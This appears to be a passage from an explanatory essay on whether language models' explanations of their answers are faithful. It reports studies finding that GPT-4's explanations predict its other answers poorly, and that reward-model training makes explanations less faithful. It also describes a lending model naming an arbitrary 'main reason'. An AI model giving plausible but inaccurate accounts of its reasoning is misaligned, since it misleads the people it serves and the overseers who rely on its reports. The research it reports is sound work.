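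Readers are not good at noticing such problems. Chen and colleagues tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 let people predict the models' answers to related questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. Someone who read this would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. On yes-or-no questions, predictions based on the explanations were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. How convincing people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it predicted other answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win people's approval may not make their explanations more accurate. Chua and Evans present evidence that training with *reward models*, programs that score a model's responses, makes explanations less faithful.

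A well-written explanation can also obscure the absence of a main cause. When the lender that adds up adverse facts refuses the applicant with four of them, all four count equally, and a printed calculation shows the tie. A language model asked for the main reason will probably name one anyway, and the applicant can't tell from "mainly because of your arrears" whether the choice was arbitrary or arrears had three times the weight of any other fact.

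A separate selector's choices are at least easy to check, because they come from a known list. A program can confirm that each cause in the text has a high score, then change the matching input and run the network again. For this applicant, the program would find that the network still refuses the application when the arrears are cleared, and the lender could correct the letter before sending it.
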